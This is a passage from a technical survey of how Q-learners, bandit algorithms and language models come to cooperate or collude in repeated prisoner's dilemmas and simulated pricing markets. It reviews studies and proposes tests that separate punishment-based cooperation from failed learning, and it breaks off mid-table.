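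This cycle is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a player could defect in the cooperative round and earn 50 points instead of 48 without being punished. The partner would defect in the next round, but it would have done so anyway, and the cycle would then continue as before.

A learner can miss this gain because of an outdated estimate. Take R = 48 and γ = 0.9. Under the cycle, the position after mutual cooperation is worth about 359 points, counting all later rounds. The position after exploiting a cooperator is worth exactly the same, since both lead to a round of mutual defection. But a pair in the cycle never visits the second position except through exploration. Its estimate may date from the time when both players always defected, when it was worth 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250. After mutual defection, the learner then compares two values:

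cooperate: 48 + 0.9 × 359 = 371

defect: 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275

The agent keeps cooperating, and while it does, it learns nothing new about the position it undervalues. It would discover the extra 2 points from defecting only if its estimate of that position came within 2/0.9, or about 2 points, of the true value. With R = 40, defecting gains 10 points, so an estimate within about 11 points is accurate enough for the agent to discover the gain. This may be why the strategy is so much rarer at R = 40.

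More exploration weakens the cycle, as expected, since random defections update the neglected estimate. Win-shift-lose-shift becomes less common, but does not disappear, when exploration is high or when learners continue to make random moves at least 5 percent of the time. Changing the starting estimates made little difference to which strategies the learners adopted.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can reach cooperative strategies such as win-stay-lose-shift from suitable starting estimates. The agent plays against a copy of itself, which removes the main obstacle described above because the copy always switches at the same moment as the agent.

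### A new partner for every supergame

So far each Q-learner has kept the same partner throughout, whereas the people changed partners after every supergame. Kasberger and colleagues narrowed this difference in two steps. In the first, the same two learners played many supergames with random endings, and each learner had a separate opening situation. Cooperation rates and strategies were similar to those in the endless game. In the second, ten learners formed a group and changed partners at random after each supergame, as the people did.

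Changing partners nearly eliminated cooperation among the learners, keeping it below 10 percent in every game except the two with R of at least 40 and a horizon of 0.95. With R = 48 and a horizon of 0.9, learners with changing partners cooperated less than 10 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people, even though the basin size is only 0.06. Changing partners is therefore the setup with the widest gap between learners and people, although it is the closest to the human experiment.

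Where cooperation survived, it mostly relied on grim trigger or close relatives of it. Win-shift-lose-shift vanished, and win-stay-lose-shift became rare. Random endings alone can't explain this change, because pairs with fixed partners also had them. A more likely reason is that a cycle needs two learners to change their behavior at about the same time. A learner that tries cooperating after mutual defection soon has a different partner, which probably still defects, so the new behavior disappears before it is reinforced. Grim trigger needs less coordination, since it stops cooperating after a single defection and tries again with the next partner.

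Two other differences could contribute to the drop. Training takes longer in groups of ten because it continues until all ten learners settle, and Kasberger and colleagues leave the effect of the extra training to future research. They also express the horizon as the chance of another round, without saying whether learners still discount later points at the same rate. If they do, later points are discounted twice. But double discounting would have affected the fixed pairs as well, and their cooperation hardly changed.

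One way to think about the difference is in terms of strategic uncertainty. A learner with a fixed partner faces a single changing strategy, and the two can adapt to each other. A learner in a group of ten faces a mixture of nine changing strategies. Basin size predicted cooperation much less well in groups, even though they are closer to the situation it describes. Kasberger and colleagues also cite *Lab to algorithms*, a 2024 working paper by Marta Boczoń, Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson, which tests basin size on Q-learners with two internal states. It too found less cooperation where the basin was larger. The learners cooperated more when they updated only the estimate for the move they had made, as ordinary Q-learners do, than when they also updated the estimate for the other move.

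### How a high correlation fits with a large gap

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that Q-learners and people cooperate under similar conditions. The correlation between their cooperation rates was above 0.8.

Across Kasberger and colleagues' twelve games, the correlation between the cooperation rates of people and baseline Q-learners is 0.87, although people cooperate 29 percentage points more on average. The correlation can be high despite this gap because it measures only whether the two sets of rates rise and fall together. Subtracting 30 points from every Q-learner rate, or halving every one, would leave it unchanged. A developer can therefore use human results to guess which of two environments will produce more cooperation among Q-learners, but not how much either will produce.

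Schaefer's two rates also measure different things. The human rate is the share of people who cooperated in the first round of their seventh supergame, in 24 combinations of payoffs and δ from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. The Q-learner rate is the share of pairs whose learned strategies return to cooperation after mutual defection and don't end up giving either player the sucker's payoff more than half the time. This measure counts in full a pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which cooperates in only half of all rounds, and excludes a pair using grim trigger, which may cooperate in every round. Schaefer also matches each human rate with an average over the 100 most similar simulated settings, rather than having the learners play the human games themselves.

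The simulations are more useful for locating the boundary between cooperation and defection. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration, with 100 pairs for each. The learners explored at a constant rate between 1 and 10 percent. The index that fitted the boundary best comes from an evolutionary model in which grim trigger and always defect compete in a population subject to random shocks. It compares the strength of the pull toward cooperation with the pull toward defection. If b is the basin size, this ratio simplifies to

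pull ratio = (1 − b)³(1 + b) / (b³(2 − b)).

At b = 1/2 the two pulls are equal, and a smaller basin makes the ratio larger. Cooperative pairs start to appear when

pull ratio > K × ε × γ/(1 − γ),

where ε is the exploration rate and K is a constant that Schaefer estimated for each learning rate. Basin size therefore still determines the left side, but the largest basin at which learners cooperate depends on the algorithm. It shrinks as exploration increases, and also as γ increases. (A higher γ still helps cooperation overall, because it shrinks the game's own basin faster.)

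Kasberger and colleagues' results offer an independent check. In one variation, their learners always explored at least 5 percent of the time (ε = 0.05). At Schaefer's highest learning rate, 0.1, K is about 1,430, so K × ε is about 71. Solving for b gives the largest basin that should permit cooperation at each discount factor.

| γ | Largest basin permitting cooperation | Cooperation in games with smaller basins | Cooperation in games with larger basins |
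|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | No such games | 0%, 0%, 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | No such games | 0%, 0%, 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 84% | 0%, 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 74%, 92% | 0.4% |

All twelve games fall on the predicted side. The closest case is R = 40 with γ = 0.9, whose basin of 0.094 is just above the limit of 0.088. Learners in that game cooperated only 3 percent of the time. Some of this precision must be luck, because Kasberger and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.15, outside the range that Schaefer studied. K rises with the learning rate, so the true limits are probably somewhat lower. Even so, for Q-learners that keep exploring, a limit of roughly 0.1 is a much better rule of thumb than the 0.5 implied by the risk threshold.

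Schaefer also applied the index to people, dropping the exploration term. The index and the risk threshold give different predictions in only one of the 24 human games, where g is 0.5, l is 3.5 and δ is 0.875. Fewer than half of the participants cooperated in that game, as the index predicts, but Schaefer acknowledges that one game is not enough to choose between the two.

### A learner trained on imitated people

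The Q-learners above had to learn to cooperate with other beginners. Blonski and colleagues instead trained a learner against simulated people, a stable population that already cooperated part of the time. A program imitated individual participants using recordings of them playing one another online at δ = 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85, sampling the moves each had made in similar situations. The learner could base its move on the previous round and the first round of the supergame. Blonski and colleagues chose this memory by comparing the earnings of learners with different memories.

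With g = 0.6 and l = 0.8, the basin size is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 at δ = 0.4, 0.36/0.64 = 0.56 at δ = 0.55 and 0.12/0.88 = 0.14 at δ = 0.85. The learner should open with cooperation if the share of conditional cooperators in the population is larger than the basin size. The share of people who opened with cooperation after their first three supergames is a rough measure of the share of conditional cooperators.

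| δ | Basin size | People who opened with cooperation | Learner's opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 41% | Defect |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53% | Defect |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77% | Cooperate |

The comparison gives the right answer each time, though the margin at δ = 0.55 is very small. If everyone who opened with cooperation was using grim trigger and everyone else always defected, defection would earn only about 2 points more per supergame at δ = 0.55, compared with 22 at δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.85, cooperation would earn 185 points more. Real participants often stopped cooperating without provocation, which grim trigger never does, so cooperation is somewhat less attractive than these figures suggest.

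The calculation also changes the meaning of the learner's agreement with the risk threshold. The threshold assumes a 50-50 mix of partners, but a learner responds to the partners it actually meets. In a population where 70 percent cooperated conditionally, it should open with cooperation at δ = 0.55, below the risk threshold of 0.583. This experiment cannot distinguish the two accounts because close to half of the participants did cooperate near the threshold. Interpolating between the observed rates puts the learner's predicted switch at a δ of about 0.56, too close to 0.583.

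The learner's partners are also the reason it cooperated much more readily than pairs of Q-learners. Most of the imitated people already opened with cooperation, so the learner did not have to wait for a partner to discover it. The learner always opened with cooperation at a basin of 0.14, while baseline pairs with a basin of 0.16 cooperated 31 percent of the time.

That advantage did not carry over to play with real people. Blonski and colleagues had new participants play the trained learner and told them that their opponent was an algorithm built to maximize its earnings. Other participants knew they were playing the imitation program. In all, 1,847 people each played ten supergames against one kind of opponent.

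| δ | Against people | Against the imitation program | Against the trained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The table gives the share of supergames that participants opened with cooperation, again excluding the first three. They cooperated less with the imitation program than with one another, although it behaved much as people did, so knowing that the opponent is a machine seems to reduce cooperation by itself. At δ = 0.85, the trained learner opened every supergame with cooperation, but participants did so less often against it than against each other. They averaged 87 points a round to the learner's 56, compared with 70 each when two people played together. The learner had found a strategy that worked well against people who thought they were playing a person, but its training included no one who knew they were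 playing a machine.

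## Testing what holds learned cooperation up

Two trained agents may cooperate in nearly every round because each would punish a defection, or because neither has learned that defecting earns more reward. The repeated game's discount-factor thresholds apply only to cooperation that depends on punishment. Cooperation that depends on poor estimates of the reward from defecting can persist at discount factors where theory rules it out, and a change in the exploration rate can end it. Cooperation rates alone don't distinguish the two cases. In experiments with people, researchers have to estimate strategies from the choices they observe, but a developer can switch off a trained agent's learning, put the agent in any situation and record its move.

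### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller was a Q-learner that chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. It therefore had 225 possible situations to learn and 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The discount factor γ was 0.95, and the market never closed, so γ was also the effective discount factor. In a single round, competing sellers would charge about 47 percent above cost, and a monopolist's markup would be about twice that.

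The study measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 percent if they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent over a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. It was 85 percent at the settings examined most closely, and fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. Timo Klein found in 2021 that Q-learners also collude when they take turns setting prices.

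The sellers could earn high profits without punishing each other. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak trained Q-learners that chose how much to produce. The learners kept output below the competitive level. They kept it even lower when they had no memory and put no weight on the future, conditions under which they couldn't deter each other.

So Calvano and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test. They let both sellers finish learning, then made one cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other seller followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first seller returned to its own strategy in the next round. The researchers then compared the first seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

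The rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices usually climbed back to their old level within five to seven rounds. In pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78 (with a cost of 1), the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. The forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the agent that made it by 3 to 4 percent, and in more than 95 percent of cases it did not raise them.

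After a small forced price cut, both sellers went lower still in the next round. This makes sense as a punishment, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not cut prices further. The sellers also punished harder in the parts of the grid where they earned more, with a correlation of 0.76. No pair learned grim trigger. A learner soon cuts its price by accident while exploring, and grim trigger would then trap both sellers at low prices.

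Calvano and colleagues also calculated each seller's best reply to the other's frozen strategy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing best replies at the prices they actually charged. On average, sellers lost 0.2 percent of profits by not playing best replies, so even a very capable opponent could have gained little by exploiting them.

### Removing the future and the memory

If punishment supports the high prices, they should fall when sellers stop valuing the future. In this market, grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor γ above about 0.4. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent at high discount factors to 16 percent at γ = 0.35. Much of that 16 percent may arise because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Settling on the next price up would by itself produce a gain of about 12 percent.

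As γ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, even though the sellers cared less about the future. Calvano and colleagues suggest that this happens because γ also affects how fast the sellers learn. Once estimates have settled, each update gives the newest payoff a relative weight of α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.15, that weight is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 and 20 times as much, 0.15, at γ = 0. Estimates that change this quickly are unreliable while the other seller is still exploring. The gain also fell as γ came very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly.

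Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than rounding would explain. This and the drop at low γ are good evidence that punishment sustained the high prices, because the same algorithm in the same market priced almost competitively when punishment was impossible or pointless. But the result does not carry over to every environment, since learners without memory can cooperate most of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

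### Coupled estimates, step by step

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explained how, using a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor G between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With G = 1.8, each earns $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor earns $1.80 and the other player $3.80. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation g and the loss l are both 0.125.

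The Q-learners in this game don't observe past moves, so each has only two value estimates, one for cooperating (investing) and one for defecting. They can't reward or punish each other's past moves, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium at every discount factor. In simulations with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.05 and 10 percent exploration, they still cooperated most of the time when G was high, with short, irregular spells of mutual defection.

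The cycle works as follows for G = 1.8, using rounded values that ignore the small effect of exploration on the estimate for cooperating.

1. Both learners prefer to cooperate, and both value cooperation at about 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36.
2. Now and then one of them defects at random and earns 3.8. The target for defecting is 3.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.2, so that estimate creeps upward by about 0.01 at a time until it passes 36.
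3. The learner for which this happens first, say Alice, starts to defect. Her partner Bob now earns only 1.8 from cooperating, and his estimate for it drops by about 0.09 a round. He soon defects as well.
4. Mutual defection pays 2, so the target for defecting is now about 34.4. Both estimates for defecting fall by about 0.08 a round, eight times as fast as they rose.
5. While they defect, Alice and Bob cooperate only in occasional random moves, so their estimates for cooperating barely change. The estimate for defecting drops below the estimate for cooperating, and both return to cooperation at almost the same time.

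Neither learner cooperates against a defector for long enough to learn how much that lowers its reward. When they switch back to cooperating together, each gets a reward of 3.6 again, which seems to confirm the old estimate. Banchio and Mantegazza call this statistical link between independent learners "spontaneous coupling".

More exploration breaks the link because it corrects the neglected estimate. In their model, coupled cooperation is possible only if the exploration rate is below

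1 − √((2 − G)/G).

At G = 1.8 the limit is 0.67, so the learners would have to move at random two thirds of the time before defection was certain to win. At G = 1.4 the limit is 0.35. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula. The result assumes that both learners start with the same estimates and that the learning rate is close to zero, so that random differences between the two average out.

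### Learners that don't know they have a partner

Coupling can also occur without Q-learning. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which firms commonly use to test prices. These algorithms track the average payoff of each action and have no information about a partner, including whether one exists. Whether two of them come to favor cooperation depends on how often their moves match.

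Take the payoffs 37, 30, 17 and 0. Let m be the share of a learner's cooperative moves that the partner matched, and n the share of its defections that the partner matched. Cooperating has then paid 30m on average, and defecting has paid 17n + 37(1 − n) = 37 − 20n. Cooperation looks better if

30m + 20n > 37.

If the partner matched 80 percent of the learner's cooperations and 80 percent of its defections, the left side is 40 and the learner prefers to cooperate. If the two choose independently, m and n add up to 1, so the left side can't exceed 30 and the learner always finds that defecting scores higher. It can miss this only when the two players' moves are correlated.

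Randomness in the algorithm destroys the correlation, so Douglas and colleagues could sort bandits by how they explore.

| Exploration | Cooperation in the long run |
|---|---|
| Random moves at a constant rate | Never |
| Random moves that die out | Sometimes, depending on chance events early on |
| No random moves (such as the "upper confidence bound" rule) | Always, if both use the same algorithm |

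Two copies of a deterministic rule that receive the same payoffs make the same moves, so each compares only the payoffs 30 and 17. A little randomness in how the rule breaks ties may not prevent this.

In the middle row, the amount of early exploration matters most. Suppose both learners move at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to whichever action paid more. The chance that both commit to cooperation is 25 percent after one random round, whatever the payoffs, and it shrinks exponentially as exploration gets longer. For the payoffs above, the paper's approximation implies that the chance falls by a factor of about ten with every 20 extra rounds.

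The top row seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose Q-learners also explored at a constant rate. The results probably differ because the two algorithms weight past payoffs differently. A bandit weights all of an action's payoffs equally, so its estimates settle down. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate keeps replacing old payoffs with new ones, so a pair of them can keep switching actions together.

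### How long cooperation without memory lasts

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, first circulated in 2024, Xu and Zhao (2026) proved that even coupled Q-learners end up defecting. Their result covers the prisoner's dilemma, price competition in which the cheapest seller takes the whole market, and several kinds of auction. They assume a fixed learning rate and a constant but very small exploration rate. As the exploration rate approaches zero, the long-run share of time the learners spend in mutual defection approaches one. But with no exploration at all, mutual cooperation can last forever.

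Learners end up defecting because mutual defection is harder to leave than mutual cooperation. One random move can be enough to start moving a pair away from cooperation. Once both learners have accurate estimates under mutual defection, they leave only if both happen to cooperate at random in the same round. That happens about once in 40 billion rounds with an exploration rate of 1 in 100,000, and about once in 400 rounds with a rate of 10 percent. This may be why Xu and Zhao's learners cooperated less at the lower rate when G was 1.6 or below, although Banchio and Mantegazza's formula predicts the opposite.

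Learned cooperation can take a very long time to end. At the lower exploration rate, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05, Xu and Zhao ran the game for a billion rounds, which would take 32 years for a seller that changed its price every second. Learners were still cooperating in the last fifth of the run if G was about 1.6 or more, which means a temptation of a third or less. With a learning rate of 0.005 and ten times as many rounds, cooperation survived only for G of about 1.8 or more.

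Xu and Zhao approximate the process by a random walk. Each random move takes the pair one step closer to permanent defection with probability p, or one step back with probability q. The expected time to reach permanent defection grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps needed if p is greater than q, and exponentially if q is greater. With 20 steps to go, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, their formula gives 180 random moves. Swapping p and q gives about 99,500. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by more than 3,000.

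The discount factor γ affects both how far the learners' estimates move and in which direction, even though these learners can't respond to anything their partner does. Every target includes γ times the learner's best estimate, so when γ is high, even a random move with a low payoff gets a high target, which inflates the estimate for that move. A learner that later defects because of an inflated estimate gets less than the estimate predicted and goes back to cooperating, so the estimate has to come down many times before defection lasts. A high γ also slows learning from actual payoffs.

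With 10 percent exploration and a learning rate of 0.05, Xu and Zhao found that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation for G up to 1.6, although Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts no change. A drop in cooperation when the discount factor falls therefore does not by itself show that the shadow of the future sustained cooperation among trained agents, because agents that are incapable of punishment can produce the same result.

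### Updating the move that wasn't made

Coupling depends on one neglected estimate, so a learner that updated both estimates every round should escape it. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this with two learners that sold identical goods and chose among 100 prices. When each learner updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, prices ended up above the competitive level. Prices were competitive when each learner updated its estimates for all 100 prices, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

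Banchio and Mantegazza show why in a version with two prices, 2 and 0.5. Both sellers earn 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns 0. Suppose both have just switched to the low price. A learner that updates only its chosen price still values the high price at about 1, from when both charged it, so it soon goes back. A learner that updates both prices records that the high price would have earned 0 against a low-priced rival. Its estimate for the high price falls quickly, so it keeps charging the low price.

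They prove more generally that a learner updating all its actions at the same speed will learn a dominant strategy if the game has one, whatever algorithms the other players use. Xu and Zhao add that in their class of games such learners reach the competitive outcome even without exploration.

A learner needs a model of the market to calculate the payoff of a move it did not make. For example, the model might estimate how many customers it would have had at another price. The result also depends on the game having a single equilibrium. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues (2023) found that updating all actions made bidding less competitive in an auction with several equilibria. The proof does not cover learners with memory either. For them, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, and better estimates need not undermine it.

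### Is reported collusion failed learning?

Several economists argue that much reported algorithmic collusion is a failure to learn. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov trace high profits to imperfect exploration. Xavier Lambin argues separately that these profits depend on both sellers experimenting at the same time. When a seller that had stopped exploring faced a new entrant that still explored, prices fell to the competitive level. On this view, the problem should mostly go away on its own, because firms would replace an algorithm that earns less than it could.

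Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, object that earlier experiments gave all agents the same settings. When settings differed, the agents had difficulty reaching an outcome in which all of them earned more than the competitive profit. To match settings, rival firms would have to agree on them or buy the same trained algorithm, and the paper cites US Federal Trade Commission staff who argue that existing law covers both. The researchers also point out that agents may do badly for a long time before they learn to cooperate, which in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could mean spending many lifetimes in prison.

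Some of Calvano and colleagues' results support the critics. Learning took an average of 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of their grid. When they gave trained sellers new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so most of what a seller had learned was specific to its partner.

But the new pairs recovered much of their profit in less than a tenth of the original training time, even with exploration switched off. Profits had also begun to rise long before the first round of training ended. And failed learning doesn't easily explain sellers that punish price cuts, earn almost as much as their best replies would, and compete when they have no memory. Grondin and colleagues themselves report that high profits for all became possible again once an agent also learned to model the others' behavior.

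Douglas and colleagues give a different reply for learners without memory. Deterministic bandits are among the best algorithms for a single learner in a stable environment, where constant random exploration is wasteful. A firm could therefore have good reasons to choose a deterministic bandit, which always ends in high prices, without ever considering its rivals.

The critics seem right about learners without memory, whose cooperation is by definition a mistake because each could earn more by defecting. Results for learners with memory vary. Calvano and colleagues' sellers mostly pass the tests, but the win-shift-lose-shift pairs in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments fail because either player could profit from defecting. Customers pay the same high price either way, but the difference matters for predicting how long the price will last and what would lower it.

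### Which equilibrium does learning select?

The folk theorem leaves a great many equilibria for learners with memory, and *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that Q-learning by itself rules out very few of them. The paper's theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which any deviation causes a loss, among strategies that depend on a limited number of past rounds. If Q-learners start with estimates close enough to those of such an equilibrium, they will, with high probability, keep playing it forever.

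If players have enough patience and memory, strict equilibria of this kind can come close to almost any payoffs the folk theorem allows. The result for Q-learners requires learning rates that start small and shrink over time. It does not establish how likely learners are to get near a given equilibrium from ordinary starting estimates, so it shows that collusion can last once it exists, but not that it will arise.

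In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (October 2026), Wang and Wu derive a definite prediction from a different learning rule. Their players hold beliefs about each other's strategies and play close to a best reply. After a long block of rounds, they check their beliefs against the observed moves and replace any that don't fit. A player whose beliefs pass the check may still explore by drawing new ones, but is less likely to do so the more it expects to earn.

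The probability of exploring is a small number ξ raised to a power that increases with the player's expected payoff. If ξ is 0.01 and the power equals the expected payoff, a player that expects a payoff of 1 explores 1 percent of the time, and one that expects 2 explores 0.01 percent of the time. Dissatisfied players therefore upset an arrangement much more often than satisfied ones, and the arrangement that lasts longest is the one that gives its worst-off player the highest payoff. As exploration and testing errors become rare, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria of this kind.

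In a market where firms choose quantities, exploring less when doing well leads firms to collude. If firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, every outcome that survives in the long run gives each firm more than the competitive profit. Profits of identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Nobody programmed the firms to maximize joint profit, and exploring less when doing well is a natural rule for a designer to build in.

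Xu and Zhao used the same concept, stochastic stability, and reached the opposite conclusion under two different assumptions. Their learners have no memory, so there is no collusive equilibrium to select, and the learners' exploration rate hardly depends on how well they are doing. The second assumption matters even without memory, since Dolgopolov showed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be the stable outcome if learners seldom try moves they estimate to be much worse.

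| Result | Learners | Conditions | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Mantegazza | Q-learners without memory | Learning rate near zero, equal starting estimates, low exploration | Cooperation most of the time or defection, depending on the starting estimates |
| Xu and Zhao | Q-learners without memory | Fixed learning rate, exploration near zero and largely independent of payoffs | Defection |
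| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues | Q-learners with limited memory | Shrinking learning rate, start close to a strict equilibrium | The equilibrium they started near |
| Wang and Wu | Players that test beliefs and know the payoffs | Exploration near zero and falling with expected payoff | The equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player |

None of these results covers the agents in most experiments, which have memory, start far from any equilibrium and stop exploring after a limited time. A developer therefore has to test the trained agents themselves.

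### Four tests, in order

Before testing, researchers should save a copy of every trained agent and record how often each pair cooperates with learning and exploration switched off. They should use many independent training runs, because the same settings can produce pairs with different strategies.

1. **Force a deviation.** Make one agent defect for a single round, let both then follow their learned strategies, and add up the deviator's discounted payoffs. Keep learning off, since coupled learners would also change their moves after a defection, which would look like punishment. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an effective discount factor of 0.8, a defection between two win-stay-lose-shift players gains 7 points at once and loses 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 in the next round. It doesn't pay, so the punishment is strong enough. If the partner carries on cooperating, the deviator keeps the 7 points,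 and fear of punishment can't be the reason for cooperating. If an agent has settled into a cycle, repeat the test from each point in the cycle.

2. **Remove memory.** Retrain both agents from the beginning without any information about earlier rounds. Hiding that information from agents that have already learned to use it would only confuse them. With one situation instead of four, the same number of random moves gives each estimate four times as many trials, so reduce exploration to match. If cooperation survives, punishment isn't necessary for it, and coupling is the likely cause. If it disappears, the agents needed their memory to cooperate.

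3. **Set the discount factor to zero.** Retrain with memory restored, and remove any outer loop that selects agents by their total reward. Cooperation that survives does not depend on the agents' valuing later rounds. Cooperation that disappears is consistent with punishment but doesn't prove it, as Xu and Zhao's learners show. Part of the change may come from faster learning, so run a second version with a lower learning rate that keeps α(1 − γ) constant. For a learner with α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95, the matching rate at γ = 0 is 0.0075. It also helps to try several discount factors on both sides of the equilibrium threshold, because cooperation that depends on punishment should be gone below it.

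4. **Retrain one agent against the frozen other.** Restore the original discount factor, keep one agent's strategy fixed and let the other learn again with plenty of exploration. Then swap roles. A frozen partner no longer changes while the learner is collecting data, so Q-learning can find the best reply. If the retrained agent still cooperates and earns no more than before, cooperation was already a best reply. If it learns to defect and earns more, the original agent had missed a profitable opportunity, and further training could end the cooperation.

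The tests are most informative in combination.

| Results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Deviation doesn't pay; cooperation disappears without memory and at zero discount; the retrained agent cooperates | Punishment, so the thresholds apply |
| Partner ignores the deviation; cooperation survives without memory; the retrained agent defects | Coupled estimates, which more exploration or updating all actions may correct |
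| Partner punishes, but the retrained agent finds a strategy that earns more | Incomplete learning, so cooperation may not last |
| Cooperation needs memory but survives at zero discount | A habit of repeating moves that happened to coincide with high rewards |

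## Language models told how likely another round is

A language model can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any training on it. Researchers then set the time horizon in the prompt, for example by writing that there is an 80 percent chance of another round. Those who have varied this probability disagree about whether it affects cooperation.

Four experiments each tested models under three stated horizons. In 2025, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, ran tournaments, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, by Zheng, Zhou and Wang, reran Dal Bó's experiment on models. In 2026, *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, compared repetition with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, by Zhu, Lin and colleagues, had models gossip about one another in a donation game. The results disagree partly because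 the stated horizons lie in different places relative to each game's equilibrium threshold.

| Experiment | Equilibrium threshold | Horizons below it | Horizons above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.9 |
| Zheng, Zhou and Wang | 0.54 | 0, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.50 | None | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.99 |

In the first three games, every horizon above the equilibrium threshold is also above the risk threshold. Theory therefore predicts a large change in cooperation in every experiment except the one by Tewolde and colleagues, where every horizon is above both thresholds and only the margin varies.

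### Tournaments with a shrinking future

Payne and Alloui-Cros used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models that each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last. They instructed the models to aim for the highest total score and to give a reason before each move. The starting population of 24 players had two copies of each model and two copies of each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Everyone played everyone else in each of five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies for the next phase.

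| Chance of ending | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% | Not tested | 2% | Not tested | 96% |

Much as the thresholds predict, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in most rounds at the two horizons where cooperation can be an equilibrium and almost never at the third, where it can't. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating at all three. In the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew to 16 of the 24 players.

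The unexpected rise in GPT-4o mini's cooperation, from 87 to 96 percent, may not reflect any change in strategy. With a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, the average match lasts 1.33 rounds, and three quarters of all choices are opening moves. With a 10 percent chance, only about a tenth are. A player that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will therefore cooperate more often in short matches. GPT-4o mini's failure to defect more when another round was less likely is more informative than the rise itself.

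Opening moves also help to rule out retaliation as an explanation for Gemini's drop in cooperation. Gemini made most of its choices before it had seen its partner do anything. Retaliation was a possible cause because by the later phases most of its partners were other copies of Gemini, which defected.

In the longer matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation varied with its partners. It rose from 85 to 93 percent when Payne and Alloui-Cros kept the chance of ending at 10 percent but replaced most of the fixed strategies with language models. That increase is as large as the difference in cooperation between a 25 and a 10 percent chance of ending. They ran each tournament only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance, but the drop to 2 percent is too large for that.

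### Any future, or a longer one?

Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so g and l are both 1. The researchers labeled the moves A0 and A1, told each model to maximize its own total points, and showed it the previous three rounds. Each model answered with a probability for each move. Every pair actually played 15 rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight to match the stated chance of reaching them.

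The results are average points, which can be converted into cooperation rates. In this game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the partner 2, so the average payoff across all players is 1 plus the cooperation rate. The last column below applies the equation for people in their fifteenth supergame to the same payoffs. It covers only first-round choices, so its trend is more comparable with the models' results than its level is.

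| Stated chance of another round | Basin size | Average payoff | Models' cooperation | Forecast for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
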